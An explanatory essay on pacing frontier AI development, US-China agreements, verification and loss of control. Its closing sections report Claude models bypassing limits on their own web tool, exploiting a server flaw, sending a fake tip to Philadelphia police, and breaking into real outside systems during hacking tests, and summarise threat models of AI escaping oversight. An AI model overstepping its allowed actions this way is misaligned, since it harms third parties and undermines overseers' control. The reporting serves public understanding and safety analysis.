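On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

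If the six-week delay stopped all American progress while Chinese developers carried on at full speed, the United States would lose about a fifth of its seven-month lead and still be about five and a half months ahead. American competitors are a bigger threat to Anthropic. If one of them were two months behind, Anthropic would lose more than two thirds of its lead over that competitor by stopping completely for six weeks.

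The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a far smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the group's model the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

The two figures differ because Anthropic delayed one stage of work on one model and did not stop its research. Its staff can still test new designs and improve existing models, and the training run may go better in January because of what they learn. The final run may also account for only a fifth or less of the compute that goes into a new model, as Cunningham estimated. If a slowdown of *T* days stops a share *f* of progress, then

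days lost = *f* × *T*

A 42-day delay that loses two to three days of progress stops only 5–7% of the progress in that period. On this estimate, Anthropic gives up about 1% of a seven-month lead, but the world gets only two or three more days to prepare. The delay could still be worthwhile if the better security prevents theft of the weights.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one group of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. The public cannot check this, but outside evaluators might be able to, since Anthropic has begun giving some of them roughly the same access its employees have.

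A repeated delay does more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland gave these median estimates, all of them very uncertain:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
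|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A 14-day wait has more effect than a single six-week delay because it recurs with each new model and delays the research that model would have done. But the estimates assume that developers keep to the waiting period for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

### Slowing down alone

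A company that slows down alone needs its competitors either to follow or to be too far behind to overtake it. Amodei hopes they will follow. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices.

There is some sign of this. Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes and disclosed that they had paused training their most capable models in September, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). But OpenAI had its own reasons for caution after the July break-in. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already accepted that companies might have to slow down so that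 society could prepare.

A company that slows down falls behind if its competitors do not slow down too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to be legally difficult, so companies may also need government support.

A law could slow all American developers together. Amodei wants an agency that can block a model, even one used only inside a company, if its safeguards are too weak for its abilities. This would reward companies for making models safer, but the agency would need good tests of how dangerous a model is. Lifland thinks such judgements will inevitably be disputed and prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure, but a cap restricts careful and careless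 companies alike, and it limits progress less as research methods improve. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI, and a new agency might struggle too.

### Slowing down while holding China back

Even a perfect American law would not slow Chinese developers. Amodei therefore wants Washington to seek cooperation with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he backs the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Anthropic did not make its six-week delay conditional on any of these bills. But the further behind China is, the longer American companies can slow down without being overtaken.

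Suppose the United States leads by *L* months and develops AI at a share *a* of its normal speed, while China develops it at a share *b*. If *b* is greater than *a*, China catches up after

*t* = *L* / (*b* − *a*)

By then American developers are (1 − *a*) × *t* months behind where they would have been at full speed. That is the extra time they have gained for safety. With a seven-month lead:

| American speed | Chinese speed | China catches up after | Extra time gained |
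|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 14 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 100% | 28 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 75% | 28 months | 14 months |
| 75% | 75% | Never | No limit |

If China continues at full speed, the United States can gain no more time than the length of its lead without falling behind, however gradually it slows down. That is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any plausible U.S. lead.

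For this strategy to work, the controls have to slow China soon and by a lot. Smuggling could defeat them, and Rhodium's scenarios suggest that strong Chinese chip production could cancel out most of their effect by 2030. American companies would also have to spend the time gained on safety instead of using it to compete with each other. Slowing down would reduce the American lead by less than the table suggests, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably slow down somewhat if American companies released better ones less often.

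### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats this modest agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation.

President Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. AI was on the agenda when they met in Beijing in May, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as the two main risks, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. When the columnist mentioned to a Chinese counterpart how slowly Washington and Moscow learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons in the Cold War, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

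In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Amodei described it as a hotline for reporting incidents. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, for example, officials could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an act of war. Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress had urged the two governments in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to discuss slowing AI development as well.

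They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to approving a computer's list of targets in a few seconds.

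None of the announced agreements limits how capable a model either country may build. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The leaders also left their dispute over AI chips unresolved, Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Washington had released its rule on renting chips three days earlier, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the two countries' improved relations.

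### How Chinese critics see the controls

Chinese officials and scholars mostly describe the American measures as an attempt to hold China back. The state-owned newspaper *Global Times* collected several responses to Amodei's September essay in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, thought Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese open models. A few days earlier, China's Ministry of Commerce had called the American accusations of distillation groundless.

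Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, raised the most substantial objection. He pointed out that Amodei accepts that slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead. Beijing has little reason to join an agreement if Washington will keep the restrictions whatever Beijing does.

The newspaper chose critics who agreed with its headline, but not all of them dismissed the dangers. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, thought AI companies exaggerate how powerful their technology is to raise their own value, but he still wanted people to take the long-term risks seriously.

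Some Chinese developers feel trapped in the race. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that delaying his company's work would achieve nothing, because others would build the same models. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). American developers give much the same reason for not stopping alone. But Liu also said he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so a slowdown that keeps Anthropic ahead is unlikely to appeal to him.

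### What an agreement would need

An agreement could gain far more time than the American lead allows, because neither country would catch up while the other waited. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of very advanced AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but let people keep using today's safe applications.

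A shared slowdown requires both governments to prefer it to a chance of winning. That is hard for China, which is behind, because freezing both sides at their current level would also freeze the American lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept permanent second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal. The threat works only if Washington would ease the pressure once China complied, which is difficult to combine with keeping export controls in place whatever China does.

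Each country would also have to catch the other cheating before the cheater gained an advantage. Inspectors could start with chips, because only a few factories make advanced ones. They could record the serial number of every new chip and later check that the chip is still in the data centre where its owner registered it. Satellite images, power connections and cooling equipment would help them look for large undeclared sites.

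Next, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing. A developer could save copies of a model's weights at regular points during training, along with the data used between them. Inspectors could pick one stretch at random, repeat it on their own machines and see whether they got nearly the same weights. This would confirm that the declared training took place, but the developer might have trained something else on the same chips at other times, so inspectors would also have to account for all of the chips' working hours.

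Older chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had diverted chips equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and American officials do not know where most of them are. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, 1.5% of that total, could repeat Kimi K3's pre-training in about two months if it ran at 40% of its top speed. It would need perhaps 14 megawatts of power, as much as many ordinary data centres use.

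Other violations would leave even less evidence. Much of post-training consists of a model producing answers, so from outside it can look like serving customers. Better methods can also raise a model's ability without new chips. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs would therefore weaken over time unless the two countries kept lowering the limit.

Inspectors inside AI companies could see more. Amodei considers evaluators with employee-like access the key to verifying any slowdown, and compares them to bank supervisors. But Beijing would be very unlikely to give Americans that kind of access to DeepSeek, and Washington would not want Chinese inspectors near Anthropic's weights. The two sides could instead run the checks on sealed, jointly guarded machines that report only whether a developer has kept to the limits. Both would still have to trust that nobody had tampered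 with the machines.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Even if the two countries cannot agree on inspections, each might hold back for fear of what the other would do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes this and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

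In their account, a state that sees a rival trying to use AI to dominate everyone else will sabotage the attempt. It might begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally bomb data centres or their power supplies. Because each state expects this, none tries. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the United States and China are already in roughly this position, and want to make it more stable. They recommend that states make clear which actions would bring which response, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

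The proposal requires no treaty and little trust. It could also give countries more reason to accept inspections, since a country that can show it is not seeking dominance is less likely to be attacked.

But a state has to know when to act, and a missile launch is much easier to see than a breakthrough in AI research. It is also unclear what counts as a bid for dominance. Anthropic trains each new model to be better than every competitor's, and a Chinese official could regard any of these models as the decisive one.

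Sabotage might also achieve little. If hackers ruined a training run, the developer could restart it from a saved copy and continue its research in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic's delay suggests that losing six weeks of pre-training might set a country back by only a few days. Bombing many data centres would do much more damage, but it would mean attacking another nuclear power's territory. That country might not believe the threat, and carrying it out could start a war.

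Secrecy also weakens attacks as a deterrent, because the victim might never realise it had been attacked. Training runs also fail because of faulty chips and bad code. The victim could also mistake one of these ordinary breakdowns for an attack and retaliate.

The threat of sabotage also conflicts with the plan to build a longer lead and use it to slow down. The further ahead the United States gets, the more reason China has to attack before it is too late. American companies could respond by hiding their work and spreading it across more sites. That would protect them from sabotage but make it harder to prove that they had slowed down.

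## What a loss of control would look like

The United States could lose control over how people use advanced AI while it still has the best models. Being overtaken by China is only one of five ways it could lose control.

| What happens | First signs | Can it be reversed? | How far it had gone by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China takes the lead | Chinese models stay ahead for months on private tests in several fields | Yes, while the United States has more compute | It has not happened |
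| Dangerous abilities spread to many people | People with little skill carry out expert attacks | No, though repairs can limit the damage | It has happened for attacks on small company networks |
| Other countries stop depending on American AI | Governments insist on models that run on their own servers, then buy Chinese chips | Slowly, as contracts end and software ages | It has begun for models but hardly for chips |
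| The government cannot direct American companies, or directs them without legal limits | Companies ignore lawful orders, or obey private requests that no law supports | Yes, while courts and Congress can still intervene | Both have happened in part |
| AI systems act against their operators' instructions | Logs show actions nobody asked for | Yes, while operators can notice and stop the system | Developers have reported many minor cases and a few serious ones |

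### China takes the lead

Chinese developers would first need more compute, from legal sales, smuggling or better chip factories at home. Their lag behind American developers would shrink from months to weeks. Then a Chinese company would build a model with an ability that no American model had, and that company and Beijing would decide who got access to it first.

In a May 2026 essay on the American lead, Anthropic imagined a Chinese developer building a model like Mythos Preview before any American developer did. In that scenario, the Chinese Communist Party could have used the model to get further into American infrastructure. Jeffrey Ding wrote in ChinAI that there was some truth in this, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a developer to share such an ability with the government. But it is unclear which companies and flaws the rules cover.

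Outsiders might not notice at first that China had taken the lead. A single ranking would not prove it, since the gap on one index changed sharply within weeks in late 2026. Anthropic thought Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models private. If the leading model were private, the first public sign might be a series of break-ins through flaws that no American model had found.

The United States could retake the lead as long as it had more compute. That would be much harder if AI did most AI research by then.

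### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's essay describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has stopped China from smuggling in chips, using foreign data centres and distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, so China cannot match a model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and the United States has more leverage to get China to cooperate on safety.

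In the other scenario, Washington has not acted. Chinese models are a few months behind, but China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers have more access to American infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries on older chips. China can spare these chips because its own developers have American ones.

In this second version, the gap between American and Chinese models is about the same as today's. Anthropic warns in its short introduction that China might overtake the United States, but that doesn't happen in the full scenario. Even in Anthropic's bad outcome, the United States has the better models but loses influence because China uses and exports AI more effectively.

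Both scenarios are forecasts of a policy's effects, and they depend on assumptions about AI that Ding disputes. The largest assumption is that "transformative" AI, which Anthropic compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, will exist by 2028.

| Anthropic's claim | Assumption or forecast | Ding's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI will exist by 2028 | Assumption | The expected date keeps moving back, and the effect on national power may take ten years or more |
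| A government can field a new military AI ability within weeks | Assumption | The evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where people have exaggerated AI's role in drones |
| The political system that builds the best AI will shape the world's rules for it | Assumption | Americans once expected the internet to spread democracy, and it did not free China, Russia or Iran |
| Tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months | Forecast if Washington acts | The controls may speed up China's own chip industry |
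| China will gain more from AI by adopting it faster | Forecast if Washington does not act | Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate |

Ding's figure is a reason to doubt that China will automatically adopt AI faster, although cloud computing may be a poor guide to AI because a Chinese company can download a good model for free.

Ding also rejects the choice between an American and a Chinese AI system, because companies use both. The American start-up Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He would have liked to see several other scenarios that he considers more likely.

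A reader replied that Ding had barely considered that AI might improve very quickly. Ding accepted that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies if it sped up its own development. But he pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". He expected a whole economy or army to need far longer to adjust.

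If Ding is right about the timing, chip controls look less attractive, because China would have time to build its own chip industry before AI mattered most. If Anthropic is right, that industry would arrive too late. American policy since May has followed neither scenario, because Washington restricted chip rentals in November but kept the H200 policy. Neither scenario includes an American government that abuses its power over AI companies, or an AI system that its operators cannot stop.

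### EternalBlue and the spread of dangerous abilities

Dangerous abilities can spread even if their owner never means to share them. The NSA's hacking tool EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a computer across a network without a password and without anyone clicking a link. Former employees said NSA staff had worried about the havoc it could cause if it got out, according to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept using the tool for more than five years.

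Then a group called the Shadow Brokers got hold of the tool. According to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, the NSA warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft, but did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files, and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. WannaCry spread on its own from computer to computer, and within days it had infected more than 300,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The United States later blamed North Korea.

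NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. NotPetya used EternalBlue but also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to get into others. It could therefore spread from one unpatched computer and disable most of a company's patched ones. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine and caused about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

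The NSA had complete control over EternalBlue until the theft and almost none afterwards. It could not get the tool back, only make it less useful by helping Microsoft fix the flaw. Two months' warning was not enough, because many people had not installed the patch.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leaks of government hacking tools to the theft of the military's Tomahawk missiles (Fortune, 2017). According to Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, the NSA's director had said that the agency reported 91% of the flaws it found to software makers. But the flaws it kept could be the most dangerous ones, because those are the most useful for spying. A thief who stole AI companies' lists of unfixed flaws could use them much as the Shadow Brokers used EternalBlue.

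Microsoft could stop EternalBlue with a single patch, but a stolen AI model that finds new flaws would still be useful to a thief after defenders had fixed the old ones. However, EternalBlue was a small program that ran on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model takes much longer to copy and needs data-centre chips to run. Defenders can also use a similar model to find and fix their own flaws.

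These differences matter less for smaller open models, which run on an office computer and which nobody can recall.

### Encryption and the loss of foreign customers

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption away from foreigners, and foreign companies began to make their own. American law treated encryption software as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. They could easily get one only for products with short keys, the secret numbers that lock and unlock a message.

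The usual limit was 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key from Netscape's export browser in eight days by trying keys on about 120 computers. Netscape's American version used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 128 bits allow 2⁸⁸ times as many as 40 bits, far too many for anyone to try.

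US export controls could not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The government investigated him for three years but never charged him. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code as a book, which people abroad scanned to rebuild the program. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

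American companies complained that the export limits on encryption were losing them sales to foreign competitors without making anyone safer. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits. They had delayed the use of strong encryption for much of a decade, which probably helped American spies. But many websites and browsers continued to support the weak export-grade keys, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick them into using those keys, including for American users.

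The same thing could happen with AI after another sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026. A foreign government might require its banks to keep their models on their own servers. By the time American companies offered better terms, the banks would have trained their staff on another system and might have little reason to return.

AI differs from encryption, which a good programmer could write alone and run on any computer. No foreign company can yet build a frontier model that way, and most foreign data centres need American chips. Foreign encryption was also as good as American encryption, whereas the best foreign AI models are still months behind American ones. The comparison with encryption fits open-weight models best, because people can copy them almost as easily as they copied PGP.

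Foreign customers are therefore likely to stop using American models before they stop buying American chips. Large orders for Huawei chips from countries that can still buy Nvidia's would be a more serious sign of lost control than wider use of Qwen.

### Government power over AI companies

The US government could lose control by having too little power over AI companies or too much. It would have too little if agencies came to depend on one or two developers and lacked the staff to check their claims. A company could then refuse an official request or release a dangerous model, and the government might have no law to stop it or be unable to do without the company. An early sign would be agencies exempting a supplier from their rules because they could not replace it. The Pentagon came close to this when it called Claude a security risk while officials were still talking to Anthropic about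 Mythos.

The government would have too much power if officials could shut down a company's products without giving reasons that a judge could review. Companies might decide that obeying every request was safer than going to court. Officials could then ask for things no law allows, such as early access for their political allies. The Stimson Center warned after the June order that tools meant to reduce AI risk can also give officials political leverage over companies. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 at the administration's request is an early sign of this.

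Courts can correct both problems. During the dispute over encryption, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued because he needed a licence to publish his own encryption code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code is a form of speech and that the licensing system violated his rights. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before it did. Bernstein could challenge the rule because it was public, but a company that receives a private letter may not be able to tell whether the government treats its competitors the same way.

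AI could also weaken these checks. Anthropic pointed out that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI might do this work instead. The company was writing about China, but the same is true of any government. An American official who wanted to spy on political opponents now needs many employees to cooperate, and some of them might refuse or tell a journalist. With a capable enough AI system, the official would need far fewer employees.

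### When AI systems act against instructions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and accessed data that should have required a token or payment. It also bypassed limits on its own web tool. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in most cases Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

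In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and sent in a tip, posing as someone who might know about a case. A filter marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic shut down the test and turned off internet access for all its internal testing. It could still stop its model, but it took more than two months to notice what the model had done.

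Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than four others, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. Someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and missed one of the four. It later searched 481 million and found no others as bad, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

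The mistaken setup only partly excuses Mythos 5's behaviour. When Anthropic edited one record to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still attacked it. In separate British tests where it was deliberately given internet access, Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

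None of this shows a model trying to escape human control. In the four break-ins, Claude gave too little weight to the limits on how it could complete its task, but it kept to the exercise it had been given, did not hide what it had done and sometimes tried to stop. The models also lacked the safeguards that ordinary customers get.

The larger concern is that a more capable system might ignore its limits when people can no longer notice or stop it in time. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, describe three ways this could happen:

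- Companies and armies gradually hand over so many decisions that switching the systems off would cause a disaster.
- Someone deliberately releases a powerful system without safeguards.
- AI systems take over AI research and improve faster than people can check the results.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI research moving ten times as fast as it does today. If developers then took 72 days to notice a problem, as Anthropic did, their systems would meanwhile have advanced by about two years of progress at today's pace. The group considers a loss of control highly likely if developers start such a process at full speed with current safeguards. That is their judgement, but the 2026 incidents show that developers can miss small problems for weeks or months.

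### Sudden or gradual

The United States would probably lose most of its control gradually. It has separate powers over chips, hosted models and its own companies, among others, and one event is unlikely to remove them all. Its encryption controls weakened over about ten years before the government gave most of them up.

But control over a particular ability can disappear in a day. One kind of hacking tool stopped being scarce as soon as people could download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The harm can also come long after the loss, so officials who wait for visible damage may act too late. The NSA had already lost EternalBlue when Microsoft released its patch, but most of the world noticed only when WannaCry struck two months later.

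AI systems acting against instructions could cause a loss of control slowly or quickly. Growing dependence on AI would take years and might look like progress at every step, while a failure during very fast AI research could happen within weeks.

Every form of loss except China taking the lead could happen while the United States is still ahead. A longer lead would delay the spread of dangerous abilities, but it would help less with the other problems and could make some of them worse. The country with the best models is likely to be the first to face their most dangerous failures. Its officials also have more power to abuse when the rest of the world depends on its companies.

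One kind of loss can also lead to another. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and damaged a foreign power company. Officials might order every American developer to cut off foreign users that night without publishing their reasons. Foreign banks and hospitals could respond by moving to Chinese models that they can run themselves. The United States would still have the best AI in the world, but fewer people abroad would use it on American terms.
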